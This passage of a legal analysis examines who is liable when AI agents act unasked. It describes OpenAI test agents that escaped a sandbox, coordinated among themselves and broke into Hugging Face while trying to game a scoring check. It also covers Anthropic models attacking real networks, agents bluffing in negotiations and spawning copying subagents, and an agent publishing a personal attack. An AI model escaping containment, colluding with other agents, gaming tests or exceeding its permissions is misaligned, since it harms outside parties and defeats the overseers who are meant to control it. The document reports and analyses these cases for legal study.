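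One option is to attribute an agent's visits to the company that made it when the company designed it to defeat a particular barrier. RMG did this by spreading requests across many addresses, and Power by switching to new ones. If Amazon's allegations are true, Perplexity did too when it updated Comet within a day of the August 2025 block. The agent's independence would then matter less than what its maker built it to get past. Visits by a crude script written to beat one shop's defenses would more clearly be the developer's acts than visits by a sophisticated agent that went wherever its user sent it.

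This approach is attractive because it separates two choices made by different people. The user chose to shop at Amazon, and Perplexity allegedly chose to evade a block that she probably knew nothing about. In the copyright cases, Denicola looked for a link between the defendant and a particular work. A decision aimed at one website supplies that kind of link, while merely offering a general-purpose browser does not.

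The August opinion does not adopt this approach, which is hard to fit into its reasoning. The panel required entry, and a company that disables a lock for someone else has not necessarily entered the building. Evading a block bears more on whether access was authorized, which the panel never reached. The approach would work better for the claims the panel left open, such as tortious interference, or for a claim under the federal statute against circumventing technical protections on copyrighted works, which Wilson Sonsini lists among the remaining possibilities.

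A court would also need to decide what counts as a barrier. Kerr's *AI Agents and the CFAA* (2026) quotes the Ninth Circuit's discussion of hiQ, which drew on law professor Orin Kerr's view that a password gate separates closed parts of the web from open ones. The Assistant does not break that gate, since the user logs in herself. Not disclosing that a visitor is an AI agent seems less serious than rewriting a program to get around a block, though both make it harder for Amazon to keep the agent out. If every request for identification counted as a barrier, website owners would get most of the power that the panel refused to give them.

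Even a careful definition would cover only evasion that somebody planned. An AI agent pursuing a goal may find its own way around a block that its developer never considered, and then no update connects the developer to that website.

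## The Hugging Face intrusion: an attack nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No customer or OpenAI employee had asked them to. Amazon and Perplexity had argued about which of two parties was using the agent in their dispute, but here OpenAI was the developer, the deployer and the user. Lawyers disagree about whether the break-in was any legal person's act, but if it was, OpenAI is the obvious candidate.

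### The test and the five days of uncertainty

OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a known weakness in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, write in *AI Gone Rogue* that OpenAI reduced the models' usual safeguards for the test. The models ran in a sandbox, a closed test environment with one controlled link to the outside.

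Agents got out of the sandbox on July 9 and entered Hugging Face's production systems two days later. On July 16 Hugging Face announced the intrusion, describing about 17,000 actions with little or no human direction. It had rebuilt the affected machines, hired forensic specialists and reported a crime, but it did not know whose models were responsible. OpenAI said on July 21 that the models were its own, as Cameron recounts in *The five-day gap*.

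A police officer who sees a driverless car make an illegal turn can trace it by its license plate. Hugging Face had no similar way to trace the intrusion, so a rule about whose act it was would have been no use to Hugging Face until OpenAI came forward. OpenAI says it learned of its own connection to the attack only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

### What METR found

OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate on its premises for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack. In a shorter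 summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased model and roughly 5% to another, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The attack grew out of an effort to cheat on the test. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the weakness the agent had to exploit was not exploitable. Agents with such tasks looked for another way to pass, and within hours they had worked out how to produce any flag without solving the task. But they expected the scoring software to check how they had obtained the flag. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked, and less to steal answers. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the flags the agents already had would have been enough to pass.

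Of 533 agents that had been communicating for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. In their recorded reasoning, agents described the attack as outside their assignment and unethical. They gave reasons for joining anyway, for example that the shared research would help many of them. They also tended to help other agents. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others gave up their own chance of passing to collect information for the group.

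If people had written these messages, a prosecutor would have plenty of evidence of a plan. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, made this point at a Senate hearing in September, according to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026). He said that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" throughout the published reports, the result "would read like a criminal indictment" and include a confession.

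### Trying to make it OpenAI's act

Ohm's substitution shows how much depends on the word "employee". If a human employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal test, OpenAI would have had to pay for the damage, according to the blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*. The post cites the legal scholar Gabriel Weil on why that rule is not available for a model. The lawyer Ahmed Ghappour likewise told TechCrunch that an AI agent is neither a person nor comparable to an employee, so a victim probably could not base a claim on the agent's own intent. (The interview appears in 凤凰网科技's *美媒：OpenAI等模型接连失控发动攻击，谁该承担法律责任？* (2026), a Chinese account of TechCrunch's report.)

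Even the employee rule might not have settled the matter, because it has an exception for frolics. OpenAI ran the test to get an accurate measurement, and the agents were trying to spoil it. A company could argue that an employee who sabotaged its research was not acting on its behalf, although courts are often generous to victims when the wrong arises from an assigned task.

The blog post also considers the rule for someone who orders a dog to attack. The dog cannot form a criminal intent, so the law relies on the owner's intent. The rule would apply to a person who builds a robot to rob banks, but OpenAI gave no order to attack Hugging Face and, by its own account, did not know the attack was happening.

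DeMott's tool theory is more promising, because it makes the user responsible even for a malfunction that nobody anticipated. The Ninth Circuit had also called Perplexity's assistant a tool, though Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* points out that the assistant was working for human users. No customer was involved here, so OpenAI is the only plausible user of its own test agents. But, as with the student's bomb threat, the theory does not establish the intent that a criminal statute requires.

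*State v. Baker* has the same limit, because Baker's state of mind was irrelevant to the speeding charge. The comparison is also imperfect because Baker's cruise control did the task he had given it, though badly. OpenAI had delegated attacks on practice targets, and Hugging Face was not one of them.

### The dispute over intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the anti-hacking statute at issue in Amazon's case, requires intentional access. Justice Department policy also requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have had that knowledge while the agents were inside Hugging Face.

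Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, thinks this is a serious obstacle. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), he says it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies were trying to hack anyone. He says an agent may be doing something intentionally, but it will be hard to attribute that to the company. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not look to the statute, as it stands today, for a charge.

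Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor in Los Angeles, is more open to the idea of a prosecution. He said the department has statutes it can use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". Cohen and colleagues identify a provision that might fit. It covers a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and as a result "recklessly causes damage". They argue that a company might be reckless if it switches off safeguards, tells a capable model to exploit software and leaves it some connection to the outside.

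Under this provision, the damage can be reckless, but the access must be intentional. Proving that OpenAI took an unreasonable risk of harming Hugging Face would meet the recklessness requirement, but it would not resolve the problem Raj and Bailey raise about intentional access.

The two precedents Cohen and colleagues offer have a similar weakness, because both support liability for unintended damage after intended access, and OpenAI denies that it intended the access. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program spread across university, government and military computers and did damage without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a trial court let a claim go forward against a carmaker whose remote software update had damaged a customer's car. Neither defendant meant to cause the damage, but Morris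 had written his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche had chosen to send the update.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, accepts that the first company this happened to could say it did not know its agents would behave this way. But he told Johnson that no company can say that after a second, third or fourth incident, so another intrusion would be at least "knowing".

Kajunju's argument seems right about the risk but may not be enough to establish the crime. A developer that runs tens of thousands of agents and has often lost control of some can be nearly certain that it will lose control again, without knowing when or who will be harmed. Criminal law does not usually treat such a forecast as knowledge of a particular harm. A construction company that builds enough towers can be almost sure that a worker will eventually fall from one, but a prosecutor would not normally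 say that it knowingly injured him. The argument is stronger if somebody saw that a particular group of agents had escaped and let them continue. In *Quoine*, the Singapore judges took much the same view of a programmer who learns of a fault and leaves the program running for profit.

Ryan Calo, a law professor who co-directs the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. In comments the lab published, he says that a company would have to be "at least reckless", which he explains as being "substantially certain the crime would occur". But the Model Penal Code treats near certainty as knowledge, a higher standard than recklessness, and the difference could decide a case like this one. OpenAI built a sandbox for its models, which suggests that it knew there was a risk of escape, but not that it was nearly certain they would get out.

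Prosecutors have shown little public interest so far. An executive order of June 2 directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally, but OpenAI did not use its agents for that purpose in any ordinary sense. In September the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should go after people who create such models intending to commit a crime. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that by mid-October there were no criminal charges, and two senators had proposed extending the statute to "AI agent operators". Britain's Computer Misuse Act also requires intent and knowledge, and HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) describes applying these requirements to the operator of an autonomous agent as "untested".

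One civil suit does accuse OpenAI of hacking. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued on September 29 under California's computer crime statute, which also covers knowingly causing someone else's computer to be accessed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST also relies on the 2025 California statute that stops a defendant from pleading that its AI caused the harm autonomously.

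Together these rules make it easier to say that OpenAI caused the access, but LASST must still show that it did so "knowingly". To meet that requirement, LASST alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok, as Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". LASST may also have to show that it is entitled to sue over a break-in at another organization. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has said he has no plans to go to court, although he wants the law to hold companies accountable for such attacks.

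### The choice to test with safeguards reduced

A negligence claim does not require anyone to have intended the access. The victim has to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this caused a foreseeable kind of harm. The claim would rest on how people at OpenAI designed, approved and monitored the test, including any failure to monitor it, so a court would not need to decide whether the agents' conduct was also OpenAI's act.

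Someone who creates a risk of injury or property damage generally owes a duty of care to the people it endangers. But American courts often refuse negligence damages for purely financial loss, and much of Hugging Face's loss was the cost of investigating and repairing its systems, so the duty may not cover it. Hugging Face could reply that an intruder who corrupts a server damages property, or that a company running attack software owes a duty to anyone the software can reach.

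Foreseeability seems easier to establish, because foreseeing the general kind of harm is enough, as with Air Canada's chatbot. OpenAI has called the behavior "unexpected" and "unprecedented", and few people would have predicted that hundreds of agents would organize themselves to study a scoring program. But OpenAI was measuring whether its models could break into software, and it put them in a sandbox because they might. A sandbox is supposed to prevent intrusions into other people's computers.

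Earlier evidence matters most for judging whether OpenAI should have foreseen the Hugging Face intrusion, because later incidents cannot show what it should have foreseen in early July. Calo says that foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen", but that will help future victims more than Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues report OpenAI's own statements that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on June 26. If the right people at OpenAI knew about these events at the time, it would be hard to call the July escape a complete surprise.

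Reducing the safeguards was not necessarily careless. A model that refuses to attack anything will score badly on a hacking test however capable it is, and a company has good reason to measure how dangerous its models are before releasing them. But a test with reduced safeguards needs stronger containment, so whether OpenAI was careless depends on what it did to provide that.

The agents' recorded reasoning is important evidence, although it cannot prove a guilty mind. Greenblatt writes that the agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive humans, and many wrote openly that their actions were out of bounds. Somebody who read those records while the agents were running could have stopped them. With tens of thousands of agents, that reader would probably have to be another AI system. Many leading companies already monitor models in testing this way, according to METR's testimony to Congress. Following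 common practice would help OpenAI's defense, but a court can find that a whole industry has been careless.

The METR investigation leaves much of this open. OpenAI and the investigators agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern. Both questions would be central to a negligence trial. The investigators also had to rely heavily on what they call "often-unreliable" AI agents to read more than a thousand long transcripts. Their findings are still good evidence of what the agents did, but much weaker evidence of whether OpenAI took reasonable care.

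### California's complaint

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, in *People v. OpenAI*. In August, a coalition of 15 states had already demanded answers about the intrusion, and Alabama had issued a subpoena. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, but not of hacking.

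The complaint nonetheless attributes the attack plainly to OpenAI. It says that agents running on OpenAI's models "launched a cyberattack on Hugging Face", and in the next sentence calls this "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", without explaining why the agents' attack counts as OpenAI's. It dismisses the idea of "rogue" AI as science fiction and says the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

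An act does not become someone's own just because they could have foreseen it. A landlord who leaves a building's front door broken can foresee a burglary and may have to compensate the tenants, but the burglar is still the one who committed it. The phrase "OpenAI's attack" sounds more natural than "the landlord's burglary" mainly because there is no other legal person to call the attacker.

The state may not need the phrase, however. The complaint applies the word "knowingly" to developing advanced models without adequate safeguards, not to the break-in. The state also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, a claim it can pursue whether or not anyone there saw the signs. On this point, it has to prove only facts about the conduct of people at OpenAI.

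The unfair competition claim rests partly on what OpenAI told the public. California says the company promised strict control and constant oversight of its tests and did not provide them. If those statements were misleading, they were misleading whether or not an agent reached Hugging Face, although the state would have found that harder to prove without the intrusion. They were also statements by people, which avoids the difficulty that the German courts faced with Grok and Google's AI Overview.

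A public nuisance is, roughly, something that interferes with the health, safety or comfort of many people at once, such as a polluted river. OpenAI could object that one attack lasting two and a half days is an event, not a continuing condition. The complaint addresses this objection in advance by treating the testing program as the danger. It says OpenAI has admitted to the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the public should not have to pay for protection against "unsafe experiments". Nuisance law is attractive here because a court can order someone to remove a danger before it hurts anybody else. Using it this way would still be a stretch, since judges have more experience applying it to hazards like pollution than to AI research.

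The remedies California seeks fit this theory. The state wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI operates and to make it give up profits from the allegedly risky practices, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. It also seeks restitution and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000 per defendant. Counting each misled customer would produce a far larger figure, but the court order is probably the more serious threat to a company of OpenAI's size.

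OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out the company over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and set up a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. The first point is a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it is awkward as a defense, because if every major lab has identified the problem, it is harder to call it unforeseeable, at least in tests that OpenAI runs from now on. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation, which conflicts with Pusateri's description of an "extensive and transparent effort".

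The case was less than three weeks old in early December, and no ruling had appeared.

### Anthropic's models and the simulation

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to review the records of its own cybersecurity tests. At the end of July it announced that Claude models had entered the production systems of three outside organizations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration that left test environments connected to the internet, even though the models' instructions stated that they had no internet access. By September 9 it had disclosed a fourth incident.

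The models had also been told they were in a simulation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic still judged their behavior misaligned, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

For a human hacker, such a mistake could be a complete defense. Suppose a security consultant breaks into a network because her employer has told her it is a practice target. She does not know the facts that make her access unauthorized, so she probably commits no crime under the federal statute. Her employer may be guilty of using her as an innocent instrument if the employer knew the network was real. If the employer made the same mistake, neither of them had the knowledge the crime requires.

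A model cannot be criminally liable, so its mistake cannot serve as a defense. Anthropic's own mistake does matter. The company wanted its models to break into the targets it had assigned, but it wrongly believed those targets were isolated from the outside world. OpenAI had not assigned Hugging Face or anything like it as a target. Anthropic's people were therefore closer to ordering the kind of conduct that occurred, even though its models had the better excuse. A hacking charge would probably fail against either company, because no one at OpenAI intended the access and no one at Anthropic knew that its models' access was unauthorized.

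The false instruction could make Anthropic's position worse in a negligence claim. A developer that tells a model to attack, and assures it that nothing it reaches is real, should expect it to attack whatever it can reach, even without predicting that agents will conspire or cheat. A victim would only have to show that a reasonable company would have checked the connection first. In Meta's case, the contractor Irregular could also be a defendant, because Meta says Irregular made the configuration error that let one of Meta's models onto the internet. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

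A court could treat a model's apparent beliefs as the company's, as it might with the records of an AI trading agent. That would close some of the gap that Raj and Ghappour describe. OpenAI would be treated as having known that the attack on Hugging Face was out of bounds, because its agents had written that it was. Anthropic could plead an honest mistake, though the evidence its models had discounted could weaken that plea. But the rule would also give every developer a reason to tell its models that the whole world is a simulation. That instruction would make a model more dangerous if it got out, and would also give the company a better defense.

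## How the courts' tests hold up when systems start, chain and pursue

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent called CreatorBot. A user asks it to "generate a comprehensive report on market trends." To gather material, CreatorBot launches a group of smaller agents, the ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of proprietary and copyrighted information. The user asked for nothing illegal and may not know that the ScraperBots exist. This design is ordinary, since by early 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all offered developers tools that could launch further agents in this way.

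Mukherjee and Chang think the owners of that information would face "a structural void" because they cannot sue the bots, the user gave only a general instruction, and the developer can say that it sells a general-purpose product with many lawful uses. The paper is dated March 4, 2026. Three weeks later, the Supreme Court narrowed contributory liability in *Cox*, which widened any void that already existed.

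### One request, five tests

Courts have used five tests in cases about machines, and they give different answers about CreatorBot. (Assume that fair use does not excuse the copying.)

Under the button test from *Cablevision*, the customer who pressed "record" made the recording. A court could treat the user's prompt as the button, which would make her strictly liable for thousands of copies she never asked for. Or it could attribute the copies to CreatorBot's developer, following the MP3tunes ruling, which held the company liable for album covers that no customer had requested. Mukherjee and Chang predict a third outcome, in which the court looks for a person who made the copies and "finds only algorithms." A court that followed MP3tunes shouldn't reach that result, but the judge in the DistroKid case came close when she relied on the absence of human involvement.

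In *Giganews*, the Ninth Circuit took volition to mean proximate cause, and that test gives a clearer answer. The user and the developer are both but-for causes, so the court would ask whether anything broke the chain of causation. The ScraperBots did not act independently of CreatorBot, and CreatorBot did not act independently of the people who built it. Mukherjee and Chang agree that if the developer built a system likely to infringe, the infringement is "the very materialization of the risk" the developer created. The user is less likely to be the proximate cause, because few people who ask for a market report expect mass copying.

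In *Quoine*, the Singapore judges looked at what the programmer had known. Direct copyright infringement does not require knowledge, so this test matters for other claims, such as inducing infringement or taking trade secrets. The developer's engineers had never thought about these publishers. Under *Quoine*, knowing of the type of problem would be enough, and internal test reports might show that the engineers knew of it. If the company never ran the tests, a court may find that it had no knowledge.

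Under the delegation principle from *State v. Baker*, where a driver was held responsible for the speed his cruise control set, the user would still be doing the research she handed over. But Baker could check his speed and brake. If CreatorBot does not tell its user about the ScraperBots, her ignorance is, as Mukherjee and Chang put it, "structurally guaranteed" by the developer's design. The principle applies at least as well to the developer, which left CreatorBot to decide how to answer customers' requests.

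The Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's shopping assistant a tool of the user, who directed it and whose own browser contacted Amazon. If the ScraperBots run on the developer's servers, only the developer's machines contact the publishers, and the user directed the copying only very loosely. A court applying the tool theory would then have good reason to find that the developer was using the tool too.

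On these facts, a publisher can sue somebody under every test, unless the court applies the button test very literally. The defendant differs from test to test, and under two of them it may be the person who knew least.

### Starting unasked

Now suppose the user installed CreatorBot in the spring and connected it to her email and calendar. One night in October, it finds a client meeting in the calendar, predicts that she will want a market report, and launches the ScraperBots while she sleeps, although she did not ask for a report.

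Some agents already work roughly like this. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes OpenClaw, software for running personal agents that wake on a schedule and can send messages on the user's behalf. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an agent of this kind had published a personal attack on him after its code was rejected. Its operator had told it to find bugs, propose fixes, respond to activity on the code-sharing site GitHub and write a blog. The operator reportedly did not review the post before it was published.

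The table shows whom a court would probably hold responsible for CreatorBot's copying, with and without a request.

| Test | The user asks for a report | CreatorBot starts unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Who pressed the button | The user, or the developer if the copies count as unrequested | The developer, or nobody |
| Proximate cause | The developer, and possibly the user | The developer |
| The programmer's knowledge | The developer, if its staff knew of this type of copying | The developer, on the same condition |
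| Voluntary delegation | The user, and arguably the developer | The developer, and the user if installing the system delegated this task |
| Tool in a user's hands | The user or the developer, depending partly on whose machines do the copying | Probably the developer |

The button test fails when a system starts on its own, because no one presses a button. If a court requires a person's command, the user and the developer both escape liability. If it accepts that a company makes the copies its system produces unasked, the publisher's case becomes easier than before, because the developer can't blame a customer. Perplexity's defense of its answer engine would not work for a system that wrote answers before anyone typed a question.

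A developer could respond by having CreatorBot display the question, "Would you like a report for Thursday's meeting?" The user clicks "yes," and under the button test she becomes the copier again, although she knows no more about the ScraperBots than when she was asleep. This is a good reason to doubt the test. A click should count for more when the person can see what she is approving.

There may also be no company running the agent, since people can run OpenClaw on their own machines, with a model from another supplier and settings they chose themselves. The delegation principle then becomes the most useful of the five, because somebody switched the agent on and left it running. It works well against an operator who gave an agent a blog and did not read what it published, but less well against a CreatorBot user who accepted the default settings months earlier. Baker set a speed, whereas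 the CreatorBot user gave the system general permission to be helpful. If that counts as delegating whatever the system later does, the principle has almost no limit, and if it does not, she escapes responsibility.

### Chains that run through several companies

A long chain of steps inside one company's system matters little for causation. Software is not an independent actor, so nothing CreatorBot does on the way to the copying should relieve the people who built it of responsibility. Chaining makes causation harder to settle when the steps pass from one company to another.

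Suppose a newspaper's archive blocks the ScraperBots, so CreatorBot hires a data broker's agent through an online marketplace. The agent copies the archive and delivers the text. CreatorBot's developer says that the broker is a separate company whose conduct was an intervening cause. The broker says that its system copied only what a customer requested, as Cablevision's did, although the customer here was another AI system, CreatorBot.

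A court that accepted both arguments would find nobody liable. It should reject the broker's argument, because the court in *Cablevision* excused the company on the understanding that a person had pressed the button. The developer's argument is better, since the broker is a legal person that could have refused the job. The developer might well escape liability, but the publisher could still sue the broker, unless the broker is in a country where a judgment would be worthless.

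Proximate cause fails more completely when no single step is wrongful. Mukherjee and Chang cite a 2020 study in which Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that pricing algorithms consistently learned to charge more than competitive prices. The algorithms did not communicate, and nobody had programmed them to collude. If real sellers used such programs, each could truthfully say that its program had only set its own prices, and the harm would be visible only when someone looked at all the prices together. Antitrust law generally forbids agreements to fix prices, but these sellers would not have made an agreement.

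The sellers here all escape liability and their customers overpay because a court has no wrongful act to connect to the harm, not because an intervening cause excuses the sellers. Human sellers can also drift toward high prices by watching each other, and they often escape antitrust liability too. But software could make such pricing much more common.

### Means that nobody chose

Goal pursuit weakens the test of the programmer's knowledge more than it weakens the courts' other tests. When a system chooses its own means, as the trading agent did when it was told only to make a profit, a court may find nobody who had those means in mind.

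*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) reports two experiments on how far current agents go beyond their instructions. In 50 trials where agents met repeated failures, none drifted from its goal. Under extreme constraints, some switched programming languages or wrote their own cryptographic code, though their prompts had suggested neither. In 100 simulated contract negotiations, agents bluffed without being told to, making up budget ceilings and claiming cost constraints that were not in their original objectives.

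The evidence is useful but limited, because the conditions were artificial and an AI coding tool, Claude Code, designed and ran the experiments and made a preliminary evaluation of the results "with minimal human steering." Still, people who use agents to negotiate should expect some bluffing.

A serious enough bluff can be fraud, and it then raises the same problem as the AI sales agent that invented a deadline. Gervais and Nay point out that a principal is generally bound by misrepresentations its agent makes within the agent's authority. That rule works for a human agent because the agent knew the statement was false, but when software bluffs, there may be no person who knew. The other side may still be able to cancel the contract, because that remedy does not always require dishonesty, but the company that used the agent and the developer that built it could both escape a claim for fraud.

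Goal pursuit also makes it harder to say what a user delegated. If CreatorBot's task includes anything that helps produce the report, the user is responsible even for a burglary it commits to that end. A court could limit her responsibility to what an ordinary user would expect the task to involve. That would be fair to her, but she would not be responsible when the agent does something extraordinary, as when agents that were nominally taking a test broke into Hugging Face. Victims are most likely to need a defendant in such cases.

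### The dispute over the responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in his 2004 article *The Responsibility Gap*. He argued that the maker or operator of a learning machine is in principle "not capable of predicting the future machine behaviour," as Mukherjee and Chang quote him. In his view, people can fairly be held responsible only for what they can control, so nobody is responsible for some of what such machines do.

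Matthias's argument is better about blame than about liability, because the law already makes the keeper of a wild animal pay for harm she could not predict. The argument also depends on how precise the prediction has to be. A developer may not know which article CreatorBot will copy, but it can know that a system rewarded for gathering data will probably copy some. Yao accepts this point, which comes from the law professor Anat Lior, but replies that it shows only that somebody owed a duty of care, not how to divide the fault among several people.

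Mukherjee and Chang also believe the gap is real, and they think it widens when many agents interact. They want to close it with evidence about how the AI system was built. An AI system cannot be at fault, but three of its features can stand in for the fault of the people behind it:

- Its goals are evidence of what those people intended.
- Its predictions are evidence of what they could have foreseen.
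- Its safeguards are evidence of how much care they took.

The framework, called Operational Agency, includes a diagram that links each person, company and AI system and gives each link a heavy, moderate or light weight. In the worked example, the developer had rewarded CreatorBot for gathering data quickly and ranked legal compliance lower. CreatorBot predicted in its records that a source was probably protected, and it went ahead anyway. Its only safeguard was a list of known pirate sites, although a filter that recognized copyright notices would have been feasible. The developer therefore gets a heavy weight, and a user who innocently asked for a report gets a light one. A user who told CreatorBot to copy a named competitor's research and bypass its access restrictions would also get a heavy weight.

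The framework works well here partly because all the evidence supports the same conclusion. Suppose instead that the developer had put legal compliance first, tested the system thoroughly and installed the better filter, and that CreatorBot still copied an archive it had misclassified as free to use. The developer now looks careful and the user still looks innocent. That result is acceptable in negligence law but not in copyright law, where someone who copies carefully has still copied. The framework measures fault, so it cannot identify the copier. Mukherjee and Chang say in a footnote that it does not address factual causation.

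Mukherjee and Chang suggest that the developer's conduct in their example could support a claim of inducement, although they describe the evidence as pointing to recklessness. After *Cox*, however, recklessness alone will not make a seller contributorily liable. A company that rewards speed over legality may not care whether its customers infringe, but it doesn't necessarily want them to.

Their account of foresight also goes too far in treating a developer as knowing the risks described in the system's training data. A large language model is trained on much of the public internet, which describes almost every risk. If the developer is taken to know all of it, foreseeability no longer distinguishes one case from another. Warnings in the system's own records are much better evidence, because they concern what actually happened.

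In an earlier paper, Mukherjee and Chang made the more radical proposal that tort law stop trying to trace causes and instead use strict liability or no-fault schemes for whole enterprises or sectors. That would deal with the careful developer more directly, but it would give up much of the newer framework's ability to distinguish careful companies from reckless ones.

### Attribution to a principal, and its limits

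Gervais and Nay are more optimistic about existing law. They argue that courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. A court can therefore treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to a person or company, without treating the agent as a legal person. They propose that courts consider how much initiative the system took, how persistently it pursued its goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how hard its behavior is to explain, and where it was deployed.

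Gervais and Nay argue that someone who gives an agent a broad mandate takes the risk of how the agent uses it, so the more freedom the agent has, the more responsible that person is. On this view, CreatorBot's developer could not disown its conduct by pointing to how much freedom it had. The argument is persuasive when applied to a company that uses an agent because it is cheaper than staff.

The rule is less persuasive when applied to an ordinary user. Gervais and Nay justify it partly by saying that principals often understand their systems better than the people on the other side. That may be true of CreatorBot's developer, but it probably isn't true of its user. The five factors help a court decide whether to treat the copying as intentional, but they are little help in deciding whose intention it was. Gervais and Nay would distribute responsibility among developers, deployers, integrators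 and users according to what each of them controlled, which is sensible but leaves most of the decision to the judge.

The proposal also goes beyond current law, which does not treat software as an employee. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's summary of the paper, notes that the five factors are not yet elements of any recognized legal test.

Gervais and Nay accept that criminal law has a gap, because punishment needs somebody to blame. They suggest asking whether the people who deployed a system consciously ignored a serious risk. They also accept that a victim may be unable to prove her case when nobody can explain the system. Courts could then presume against a defendant that controls a system and cannot explain what it did.

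When there is a gap in criminal law, the person nearest the system is sometimes held responsible, as happened after Uber's fatal crash in Arizona. According to Mukherjee and Chang, prosecutors wrote in 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation," and later charged the safety driver. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone," because she takes the blame for a system she barely controlled.

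### Dividing responsibility by what the user authorized

Yao looks at the point where the agent departed from what the user had authorized. If the user controls each step, the system is a tool, and ordinary product law applies. If the user sets a goal and the agent picks the means, Yao compares her to someone who hires an independent contractor. She generally does not answer for the contractor's methods unless she controlled or approved them. If the agent substitutes a goal of its own, Yao compares it to an employee on a frolic, and the user is free of responsibility altogether. (Yao treats a user who follows the system's advice separately, as someone relying on a consultant whose work she should check.)

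In a case the New York Times reported in March 2026, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay, the organizers threatened to bar him, and he eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao thinks Heyneman authorized the goal but not the sponsorship, so whoever let the agent make such commitments without asking him should bear at least part of the loss. This is a good answer to who should pay in the end, but it does not settle whether the organizers could have held Heyneman to the deal. That depends on contract law and on what they had reason to suspect.

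Yao would have a court classify a harmful step by checking the agent's records for four things: a goal set by a person, a chain of steps connecting that goal to the harm, permission for the step, and any high-risk action taken without confirmation. CreatorBot's user set a goal, and the copying served it, so the contractor comparison applies. She is probably not liable, and a court would look next at the developer, whose system copied other people's work on a large scale without asking her.

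When CreatorBot starts unasked, the user may not have set any goal. Under Yao's approach, the agent is then on a frolic, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. Yao's approach therefore handles initiation better than the button test. Intermediate cases will be hard, because a user who connects her calendar to a research assistant has arguably set some kind of goal.

The comparisons to contractors and to employees on a frolic share a weakness. Both rules excuse whoever did the hiring partly because the injured person can still sue the contractor or employee. An AI agent cannot be held responsible in this way, so Yao has to bring in the developer through product liability, a separate body of law with its own requirements. Mukherjee and Chang point out that American courts have often refused to treat software as a product.

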